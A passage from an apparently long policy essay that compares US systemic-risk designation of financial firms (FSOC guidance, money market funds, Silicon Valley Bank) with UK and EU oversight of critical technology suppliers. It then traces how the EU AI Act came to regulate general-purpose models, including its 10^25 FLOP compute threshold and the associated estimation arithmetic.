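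Under the proposal, an activities-based review would have two steps. The Council would first assess what could trigger a risk, how it would spread, how it would affect the financial system and whether the damage would reach the wider economy. It would then work with the responsible regulators. It could notify an agency of the risk in writing and ask what the agency planned to do, what effect it expected and when it would act. If the answer was inadequate, the Council could publish a nonbinding recommendation under section 120 of the Act. If no federal or state agency had authority over the activity, the Council could only suggest legislation to Congress.

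A firm under review would also get a chance to avoid designation. After a preliminary evaluation, the Council would identify steps that the firm or its regulators could take, and would expect them to address the material risks within 180 days. GE Capital restructured after the Council designated it. The proposed procedure would encourage firms to do so beforehand and save them the cost of federal supervision. A firm in serious trouble may not have 180 days. AIG's final crisis took about a week. Section 113 lets the Council skip the usual notice and hearing in an emergency, but designation at that stage would come too late for the firm to build up capital.

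The requirement to estimate the likelihood of distress may matter more than it appears to, because the estimate feeds into the cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a firm's failure would cost the economy $500 billion and federal supervision would halve the chance of failure. If that chance is 1 per cent a year, supervision prevents an expected loss of $2.5 billion a year. If it is 0.1 per cent, the figure is $250 million. A supervisory regime that costs $1 billion a year would therefore pass the test only at the higher probability. Nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably, so the result may depend mostly on which one is assumed. The Council proposes to use ranges where appropriate and to draw on past failures, but also to consider risks without historical precedent.

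The 2026 proposal also has a new provision that would treat impediments to economic growth as potential risks to financial stability. According to the Council's notice in the Federal Register, these impediments could include unduly burdensome regulation. The provision makes some sense, since borrowers default more often in a stagnant economy, but it means that a body created to find gaps in regulation could also classify regulation as a source of systemic risk. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) and has long argued for the activities-based approach. Its members include firms that might otherwise be candidates for designation.

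The Council had not finalized the proposal by autumn 2026. Comments closed on 14 May, and US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the Council's 15 July meeting states that work on a final version would continue. At its next reported meeting, on 29 September, the Council approved a budget and minutes, but *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on the guidance. The 2023 version therefore still applied, at least formally.

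If finalized, the proposed guidance would be harder to reverse than the 2023 version. In March 2019 the Council adopted a rule that it would consult the public before changing its designation guidance. In 2023 it put its methods for analysing risk in a separate document that the rule did not cover. Sullivan & Cromwell explain that the proposal would merge those methods into the guidance, so a later Council would have to consult the public before departing from them.

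### When risk belongs to a firm and when it belongs to a practice

These reversals followed elections, but which approach suits which risk is also a theoretical question. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) define an activity-based rule as one that constrains an activity on its own, whoever performs it, and an entity-based rule as one that constrains a firm's combination of activities. By this definition, a capital requirement for a whole bank is entity-based even if every bank in the country must meet it, because the amount depends on everything the bank does.

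The argument for entity-based rules is that some risks arise only when a firm combines activities. Taking deposits is fairly harmless if they are held in cash, and so is making 20-year loans with money borrowed for 20 years. But a bank that uses deposits to make 20-year loans can fail in an afternoon if depositors rush to withdraw. Separate rules for deposits and loans would miss the mismatch between them.

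AIG's problem had the same structure, and a simplified example shows why separate rules can fail. Suppose a group has $10 billion in cash. In a bad week, its swap buyers could demand up to $8 billion and the borrowers of its bonds up to $7 billion. The swaps regulator checks that the group can pay $8 billion, and the regulator of bond lending checks that it can pay $7 billion. Both are satisfied, but they have counted the same cash, and the group would be $5 billion short if both demands arrived in full together. The regulators could require separate reserves totaling $15 billion, but that would be wasteful if the two demands seldom coincided, and someone would still have to know that the group had both businesses.

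Activity-based rules make more sense when the harm comes from many firms doing the same thing, as in the earlier example of 20 investment funds selling the same bonds at once. Strengthening only the largest firm would leave the others unchanged, and the activity might move to them. Applying the same rule to every firm also prevents the competitive distortion that the insurers complained about.

Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2019), in *Regulating Entities and Activities*, argue that policymakers were wrong to treat entity-based and activities-based regulation as substitutes. They consider both essential because either one alone leaves gaps, and they warn that regulators can effectively abolish entity-based designation by adding onerous procedures, without changing the statute. They also object that an activities-based approach needs regulators with authority over an activity wherever it occurs,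 while in the United States that authority is divided among many federal and state agencies. A practice that spans insurers, funds and banks might need several agencies to write matching rules, and the Council cannot compel any of them to act.

Defenders of the 2019 and 2026 approach can answer that it still lets the Council designate a firm if other measures fail. Trying those measures first also makes some sense, because a rule that removes the danger from every firm makes it unnecessary to single one out. This answer is convincing if the risk comes from a shared practice, but if it comes from one firm's combination of businesses, the first step is misdirected and the delay may be harmful.

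### Money market funds in March 2020

A run on money market funds in March 2020 is a good test of the theory, because no individual fund was systemic and the Council had designated none of them. These funds pool investors' cash, lend it for short periods and let them withdraw at short notice. "Prime" funds lend largely to companies and banks, often by buying commercial paper. In a panic, many investors withdraw at once, the funds try to sell commercial paper that few people want, and companies struggle to borrow.

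Regulators had seen this happen in 2008, when the Reserve Primary Fund lost money on Lehman Brothers' debt. The Council responded with something close to an activities-based approach. In November 2012 it proposed recommendations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the funds, and in 2014 the SEC adopted reforms of its own. If a prime fund's weekly liquid assets (those it could turn into cash within five business days) fell below 30 per cent of its total assets, the reforms let it charge investors a fee for withdrawing or suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days.

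The SEC intended the fees and suspensions to slow a run. But investors could see each fund's ratio every day, and anyone who feared a suspension had a reason to leave before the fund reached the line. The arithmetic gave them little time. Consider a fund with $100 million in assets, of which $35 million is liquid. If it pays withdrawals of *r* million dollars from its liquid assets, it reaches the line when

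(35 − *r*) ÷ (100 − *r*) = 0.30,

which gives *r* ≈ 7.1. Withdrawals of about 7 per cent are therefore enough, even though the fund began with liquid assets equal to 35 per cent.

In two weeks in March 2020, investors withdrew about $100 billion, or 30 per cent of assets, from the prime funds open to outside institutions, according to a December 2020 report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a group of senior American regulators. The Federal Reserve announced on 18 March that it would lend to banks that bought assets from the funds, and the run subsided. Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found evidence that the possibility of fees and suspensions had made the run worse. That possibility cannot explain the whole run, since investors were selling nearly everything for cash that month. In 2023 the SEC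 removed the link between the 30 per cent liquid-asset threshold and the fees and suspensions, and raised the amount of liquid assets that funds must hold.

The episode supports the claim that some systemic risk comes from a practice that many firms share. Designating one large fund would have left the others unchanged, and its investors might have moved to them. Making a fund's manager absorb the losses would also have been hard, because a fund's assets and losses belong to its investors. But the episode also counts against the idea that activity-based rules are safer, because a rule that applies to everyone can itself make everyone act at once. Every fund had the same 30 per cent threshold, so investors in every fund had the same reason to leave early.

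Conditions were also unusually favourable for an activities-based approach, because one agency had clear authority over the funds and had already dealt with a similar run. Still, almost 15 years passed between the failure of the Reserve Primary Fund and the 2023 reforms, and taxpayers backed the funds twice in that time.

### Suppliers on which many firms depend

Neither approach deals well with a technology company that sells services to thousands of banks. Such a company has no deposits to lose and does not itself carry out a financial activity. The Council could not designate Amazon Web Services under Section 113, for example, because its revenue comes mostly from outside finance. American banking agencies can examine companies that provide services to banks, but they have no comparable list of systemic suppliers.

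The EU and the UK have each created a regime for overseeing suppliers to financial firms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers suppliers of information and communication technology. In the UK, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring cloud providers in 2018, according to HM Treasury (2024). The committee concluded in 2021 that dependence on a few suppliers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly. Parliament created the UK regime in 2023.

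| | EU: critical technology providers | UK: critical third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets | The Treasury, generally on the regulators' recommendation |
| Criteria | How far a failure would disrupt finance, how important the dependent firms are, whether they rely on the supplier for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it | Whether failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it |
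| Designated | 19 on the first list, in November 2025 | 4 from July 2026, then 5 more in November |

The EU's first list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026). One of the three European authorities becomes each supplier's lead overseer and can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to provide information or admit inspectors, the overseer can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for at most six months. National regulators can also order banks to stop using a supplier, but that threat is hard to carry out if the banks cannot easily replace it.

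The UK first designated the European or British subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November 2026 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. This second group is more varied. BlackRock, best known as an investment manager, also sells Aladdin, a software platform that other institutions use to manage investments, and Form3 processes payments. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the government expects the total number of designated firms to remain small. Who will pay for the regime is still undecided. *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (Financial News, 2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments on how the regulators should recover their costs.

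In the UK, the Treasury decides whether to designate a supplier by judging what would happen if the supplier's services failed. The duty-holder is a particular legal entity, such as Google Cloud EMEA Limited. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* states that oversight covers only the systemic services that the supplier provides to finance. The supplier must identify and manage risks to those services and tell regulators and customers promptly about major incidents. Banks remain responsible for their choice of supplier and their contingency plans, according to *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the three UK regulators that share the oversight. Designation therefore adds a duty-holder without releasing the existing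 ones. This avoids some of the incentive problem that Laufer and colleagues describe, in which a firm does less because the law puts the whole burden on another.

No company whose main business is training AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the EU's first list or among the UK's nine. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM develop models, but regulators designated them as suppliers of cloud and other technology services. UK oversight would reach a model that a bank uses through Google Cloud only if the regulators count that model among the systemic services.

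While the regime was still a proposal, the UK's FCA said that it could cover systemic AI providers, and that the regime's concept of a service was broad enough to include bias or poor robustness in a widely used model, according to Pinsent Masons. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee called on the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury has so far acted only on the part of the request about cloud providers.

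Survey evidence gives some support for starting with the cloud. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three cloud providers made up 73 per cent of those that firms reported using for AI, compared with 44 per cent for the top three model providers. But dependence on outside AI is growing. Third parties supplied a third of all AI uses in that survey, up from 17 per cent in 2022. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition found third-party AI in 53 per cent of the systems that firms consider most important. That figure covers a narrower group of systems, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

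### What firm-level designation left unassigned

American firm-level designation missed money market funds because each was too small, and cloud providers because they were in the wrong industry. It can also miss firms just below a threshold. In 2018 Congress raised the line for the strictest automatic standards on banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, while letting the Federal Reserve apply some of them from $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. In March 2023 its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and it failed the next morning. Two days later the authorities invoked an emergency exception for systemic risk to protect all of its depositors, including those above the insurance limit, even though regulators had treated the bank as less than systemic before it failed.

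The threshold was only one cause, as supervisors had also been slow to make the bank fix problems they had identified. But the bank's danger to others depended on features that its total assets did not capture. More than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and many of its customers were technology companies that shared investors and heard the same rumours.

The largest gap since 2018 has come from the Council not using its designation power. It can still place any large nonbank financial firm under federal supervision, but its list of designated firms has been empty for eight years, so no nonbank firm has the extra duties, whatever its size or connections. Someone who read only the statute would wrongly conclude that American law makes large insurers and lenders responsible for their systemic risk.

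### How far the comparison with AI holds

Parts of the theory apply fairly well to AI. The case for looking at a whole firm applies to a developer whose models are more dangerous together than apart. The 300 retailers in the purchasing-agent example resemble the money market funds, though the comparison may understate the problem, because 300 copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake on the same input, while fund managers copy each other only loosely.

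The supplier regimes look like an even closer match, because the retailers depend on Firm C as a supplier, but the duties mostly concern resilience, meaning whether the service keeps running and recovers quickly. Firm C's agent kept running while it placed bad orders. The FCA's remark about bias and robustness suggests that regulators could read "disruption" broadly enough to include such a failure. Otherwise, a supplier could satisfy every duty even if its model gave all of its customers wrong results.

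The comparison between financial firms and AI developers fails most clearly when assets change hands. When GE Capital sold a loan to Wells Fargo, it no longer held the loan, total lending stayed the same, and regulators could follow the loan to its new owner. A developer that sells copies of its model weights to ten buyers still has the weights, so eleven organisations then have the full capability. Selling assets can therefore reduce a financial firm's systemic importance, but selling or publishing a model may only increase the number of places from which harm can come. An AI law that let a developer shed its duties by transferring a model would need to account for what the developer had kept and who else now had the model.

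Copying also changes what happens when a firm fails. A failed bank stops paying creditors who were relying on it. If a developer that runs its model only on its own servers fails, its customers lose a service, much as they would if a cloud provider closed. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it. This protects customers better against the developer's failure, but no firm remains that could withdraw the model or correct a fault in every copy. A plan for orderly failure would have to address the lost service in the first case and the absence of anyone in charge in the second.

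Finance also differs from AI in having a common unit of measurement, money. Accountants can add a subsidiary's debts to its parent's, and the Basel Committee can express a bank's exposures as a share of a worldwide total. Capabilities can't be added this way. Two models that each score 50 per cent on a test of biological knowledge may know the same half of the subject or different halves, and neither score measures what someone could do with both models. Producing the equivalent of a consolidated balance sheet for a developer's models would require testing them in combination.

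Finally, an activities-based approach needs a regulator for the activity. Finance has many, but Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz thought the division of authority among these regulators made the approach unreliable. Some uses of AI, such as in lending or medical devices, already have a strong regulator. For others, such as an agent that buys inventory for shops or a private user who asks a model for help with a pathogen, there may be a law against the eventual harm but no agency that supervises the activity beforehand. Under its 2026 proposal, the Council would ask Congress for a law when an activity has no regulator.

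## The EU moves from AI systems to AI models, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, dated 21 April 2021, resembled the activities-based approach in finance. It regulated AI systems by their use and took little account of who had trained the underlying model. Negotiators changed the unit three times before the Act became law in 2024. The final text also included a class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and put extra duties on their providers.

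### Systems with an intended purpose

The 2021 draft used the AI system as its unit and set duties according to the system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specified in the instructions and sales material. The draft banned a few uses and listed others as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A provider of a high-risk system would have had to manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The European Commission estimated that the draft would impose no duties on 85 per cent of AI systems.

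This method suits a product with one use. A language model that can draft letters, write software and rank job applicants has no single intended purpose, so its developer could sell access to it without naming any high-risk use. The duties would then fall on whichever firm turned the model into a hiring tool, even though that firm could not retrain it and might know little about its training data. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council of the EU (where national governments negotiate legislation), proposed making this outcome explicit.

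France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and went in the opposite direction. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* describes a French text that national officials discussed on 17 May. The text defined general-purpose AI systems by the broad functions they perform, such as image and speech recognition, and included open-source software. The Council's agreed position of 6 December 2022 had a new Title IA on such systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. Some of the high-risk requirements, once adapted by the Commission, would apply to any general-purpose system that others might use for a high-risk purpose. A provider could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long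 as it did so in good faith.

The negotiators made this first change, which brought general-purpose AI into the Act, because they had noticed that a rule about intended purpose left out the firms with the most control over a model. They were not responding to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, more than six months after the French text and only six days before the Council adopted its position.

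### ChatGPT and foundation models

ChatGPT had much more influence on the European Parliament, which had not yet settled its position. Lenhart's *EU AI Act* describes policymakers who suddenly had to fit tools with many shifting purposes into rules designed for narrow tools. ChatGPT also made the supply chain easier to see. Millions of people used OpenAI's own chatbot, while other firms built products on its models. Rules for the chatbot would not have covered those products, and regulating each product would have affected OpenAI only indirectly.

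On 14 June 2023 the Parliament adopted a position that made the foundation model a unit of regulation. It defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The provider's duties would no longer depend on whether the model was put to a high-risk use downstream. The provider would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have to check its training data, write documentation for downstream firms and register the model in an EU database.

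The Parliament set no size threshold, so a start-up with a modest language model would have had largely the same duties as OpenAI. The Commission instead proposed tiers, with heavier duties for models that had high-impact capabilities. By autumn, negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission had agreed on a tiered approach, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*.

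### The objections of November 2023

France, Germany and Italy then turned against statutory rules for models. In a joint paper circulated on 18 November 2023, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems, not in the technology itself. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct. Developers would have to produce a model card for each model, with details such as its number of parameters, intended uses, limitations, bias studies and security tests. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the codes without correcting the breaches. The three governments also rejected any two-tier approach.

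Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* calls the paper a U-turn, and Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the change to pressure from domestic AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were developing foundation models. The Decoder quotes the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, as saying that Europe needed to regulate applications, not technology, to play in the "top AI league". Fifteen industry associations led by CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, also asked for rules only on high-risk applications.

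The three governments' argument is strong when an identifiable professional is in charge of how the AI is used. Whether a language model wrongly rejects loan applicants depends heavily on how a bank configures it, and the bank can test for the fault. The argument is weak for misuse. Someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen has not bought a system intended for that purpose, so the developer is often the only party a regulator could usefully approach before the harm occurs. The governments' opposition to tiers is also odd, since a high threshold would have spared most European developers.

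The Commission responded with a compromise text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. The three governments got a code of practice as one way for providers to comply, lighter duties for open-source models outside the top tier, and a threshold that few European models would reach. They did not get self-regulation, as the duties are binding and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

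The drafts give different results for the purchasing agent in the running example, in which Firm A trains the model, Firm B fine-tunes it and Firm C sells the agent to 300 retailers.

| Text | Unit | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | AI system with an intended purpose | Probably nobody, because ordering stock is not a high-risk use |
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose AI system | Firm A, unless it rules out high-risk uses |
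| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation model | Firm A |
| Final Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model, with extra duties for systemic risk | Firm A, including the extra duties |

Firm B's position under the final Act depends on how much it changed the model, a question the Commission addressed in 2025.

### How a model enters the class

The final rule depends on three definitions in Article 3:

- **General-purpose AI model, Article 3(63):** a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many downstream systems. Models still in research, development or prototyping before their release do not count.
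- **High-impact capabilities, Article 3(64):** capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models.
- **Systemic risk, Article 3(65):** a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that can spread at scale across the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

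Under Article 51, a model enters the class either automatically, if it has high-impact capabilities, or by a decision of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Benchmark results could in principle put a model below this threshold in the class too, but the Commission does not expect providers to notify it of such models unless it has designated them.

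To designate a model by decision, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for judging this:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
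- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high if the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end-users.

The last two criteria concern how widely people use a model, not how capable it is. The Commission's Joint Research Centre studied reach as a criterion in one of six reports on general-purpose models published together (European Commission, 2025).

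When a model qualifies automatically, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* requires the provider to act first by notifying the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. Providers usually know this before the model meets the condition, because they have to reserve computing power in advance. The Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before they begin a large training run.

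When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Article 55 duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties stop applying to that model.

Whether safeguards should take a model out of the systemic-risk class is open to dispute. Hacker and colleagues read the Act as requiring systemic risk in addition to high-impact capabilities, so a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might not belong in the class. The Commission generally does not accept this argument, because it regards safeguards as reducing a risk the model still presents. It would consider evidence that the model's capabilities fall short of the most advanced. The Commission's position is safer because users can sometimes remove safeguards, especially from a model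 with published weights, and because a provider whose model left the class due to its safeguards would no longer have an Article 55 duty to maintain them.

Under the automatic route, the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP has to show that its model is an exception. In the MetLife case, the burden was on the American regulators, who lost because they didn't meet it. The Financial Stability Oversight Council had to show how MetLife's distress would damage the economy. A designation under Annex XIII would be more like MetLife's, since the Commission would have to justify its judgement about a particular model. After six months, the provider could ask for a reassessment if it had new and detailed reasons.

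### Estimating training compute

A common approximation for training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

Consider a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is close to the figures Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024:

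6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training data would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction should then be counted in the formula. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters per token, its estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

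The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the training time. For example, 16,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and achieve 40 per cent of it, would need about 65 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A regulator that knew which data centre a developer had used, and for how long, could use this method to check the developer's figure roughly.

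The total includes the computation the provider uses for its own fine-tuning and to generate private synthetic data, which is artificial training data that often comes from another model. It excludes the computation used in the original training of that other model and the computation the finished model uses to answer questions.

The legislators set the threshold to capture the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that reaching it cost tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. As of 27 July 2026, the text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still sets the threshold at 10^25.

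### What the provider must do

Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The provider must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Releasing the model as open source does not remove these duties. The cybersecurity duty covers accidental leaks and theft of the model, according to the recitals reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*.

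Whether the duties apply therefore depends on the model, but they fall on its provider. The Act's rules for AI systems also bind deployers, importers and distributors, but its rules for general-purpose models bind only the provider. An employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market has no duties under the rules for general-purpose models. The Act also classifies each model separately, so a provider's size and its other models do not affect the classification. If a firm has two models that are dangerous only in combination, and neither is classified as having systemic risk, Article 55 imposes no duties on the firm.

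The duty looks wide because it includes risks from use, but which risks it includes has been controversial. A March 2025 draft of the code of practice made it voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), the Act's negotiators objected, telling Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, that they had never intended this.

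The final code, from July 2025, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues note that the list omits large-scale discrimination and false information, although the code's general process for identifying risks may still cover them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers must address, so the AI Office may interpret the duty more broadly than the code's list suggests.

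### The case for the model as the unit

If the unit is the model, a single fix by its developer can reach every product built on it. Suppose 1,000 firms build products on the same model, and it reveals confidential text whenever a user phrases a request in a certain way. If only the product makers have duties, each has to discover the flaw for itself, and those that use the model through the developer's servers cannot correct its weights. They can add filters, but these will vary in quality. A developer that hosts the model can correct the flaw once for all 1,000 products. If a thorough test costs €50,000, testing once instead of 1,000 times also saves almost €50 million.

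Small integrators would benefit most from broader rules on model developers. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), an industry association, cited Commission data suggesting that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring a single AI product to market under the Act. It supported limiting the rules on foundation models to transparency, but its figure can also support broader rules, because a small firm may not have to repeat work that the developer has already done.

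A developer can also act earlier than anyone else. It can test for dangerous capabilities before release, when there are no downstream products for a regulator to examine.

However, if integrators have downloaded the weights, each has to install the corrected version, and some will not. According to the Act's recitals, compliance measures may be harder to implement after an open-source release, which is a reason for early notification. Fine-tuning can also undo a fix or introduce a new fault, such as the tendency of Firm B's version to treat shortage warnings as true. Lenhart adds that a provider may be unable to predict every high-risk setting in which others will use its model. Any flaw the developer misses will also be present in all 1,000 products.

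### Weaker and older models

Hacker and colleagues object that the Act leaves out widely used weaker models. How far it does so depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. If it means that only highly capable models pose that category of risk, the definition excludes too much, because older models also pose risks in the same categories, such as help with cyberattacks. If it is enough that the most advanced models have the relevant capability, even when other models have it too, then ordinary text generation qualifies and the Act could cover mass discrimination.

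Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broader meaning but conclude that the Act, the code and the Commission's guidelines support a narrower one. In this narrower sense, a risk is specific if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success with an older model and a 1 in 100 chance with a new one. The new model multiplies the risk by ten, so it is specific. Now suppose both models wrongly reject 5 per cent of qualified job applicants from a minority group. The newer model does not increase this risk, so the risk is not systemic under the Act, even if thousands of employers use the models.

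One of their real-world examples is people using image models far less capable than frontier models to create fake nude images of real people. The EU eventually addressed this harm by regulating the use. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content, regardless of how capable the underlying model is.

The purchasing agent raises a similar problem. Firm A's model is in the class, so Firm A has Article 55 duties. But a weaker model that acted on false shortage warnings could cause the same rush of orders, so the risk is probably not specific to high-impact capabilities, and Firm A might not have to assess it. One of the Act's recitals supports including the risk because it mentions events that set off a chain reaction, but a recital cannot override a definition.

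Hacker and colleagues also describe a "moving target problem". Suppose 20,000 firms use a model that is among the most advanced when it is released. Two years later, newer models are far more capable and it no longer fits the definition, even though the same firms still use it for the same tasks and its risk is unchanged. If progress stalls, it also becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced.

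The compute presumption reduces this problem in practice, because a model's training compute does not fall when better models appear. An older model above 10^25 FLOP stays in the class unless its provider persuades the Commission that it has fallen behind newer models, or the Commission raises the threshold, which could release many models at once.

There is also a reasonable argument for letting some models leave the class. In its 2024 explanation, the Commission expected the class to change as society adapts to more advanced AI. A criminal with access to a better model gains little from an old one, and defenders may already have fixed the weaknesses the old one can find. But this argument applies only to misuse. The existence of a better model does not help job applicants whom an old model unfairly rejects.

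Annex XIII might allow the Commission to designate a weaker model with very many users, much as the EU's Digital Services Act designates large platforms, because Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact" and the annex lists the number of users as a criterion. But the definition of systemic risk requires a connection to high-impact capabilities, so a provider would have grounds to challenge the decision. Hacker and colleagues propose defining systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and stating separately which models Article 55 covers.

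### Designations and the public list

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have designated any model by decision or published the list of models that Article 52 requires. Its July 2026 announcement on enforcement mentions neither. The AI Office seems to have its own view of which providers have models in the class. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, and asked the providers with models in the class additional questions about Article 55.

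Article 52 sets no deadline for the list and requires the Commission to protect trade secrets when publishing it. Without a list, an integrator such as Firm C has no official place to check whether the model it depends on is in the class, and outsiders cannot easily notice when a provider has failed to notify. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament make a related complaint, that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including the compute figures.

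## Training compute becomes a weaker guide to risk, 2023 to 2025

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold is based on the assumption that a model's training compute is a reasonable guide to its capabilities. American policymakers assumed the same in 2023 and 2024 but set a threshold ten times higher. The assumption held up fairly well until September 2024, when OpenAI released two models that owed much of their ability to factors other than training compute. Some of the methods that have since weakened the link between compute and capability change the model itself, while others change only how people run it. The latter methods bear on whether the model is the right unit to designate.

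### Why policymakers chose compute

By 2023, developers knew that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as they train it with more computation and data. In simplified form,

error = E + k × C^(−a)

where C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and k and a are constants estimated from earlier training runs. If a is 0.1, ten times as much compute cuts the removable part of the error by about a fifth. Better prediction generally came with better performance on useful tasks, so a developer could forecast roughly how good a model would be before paying for it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that regulators could do the same, and could find the few firms that mattered by tracking scarce chips and energy.

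Compute also has practical advantages, which the Institute for Law & AI sets out in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, a regulator can verify it, and it is hard to manipulate. Capabilities can generally be measured only once the model exists, which is too late for a rule about how to train it safely.

President Biden relied on training compute in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order's main definition covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Nobody could apply that definition with certainty, so the order also set a numerical test to use until the Department of Commerce wrote its own. Companies had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training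 data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The most capable models of the time had been trained with 5×10^25 operations or fewer, so the general threshold would first apply to the next generation. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties at the same compute threshold. Developers of covered models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

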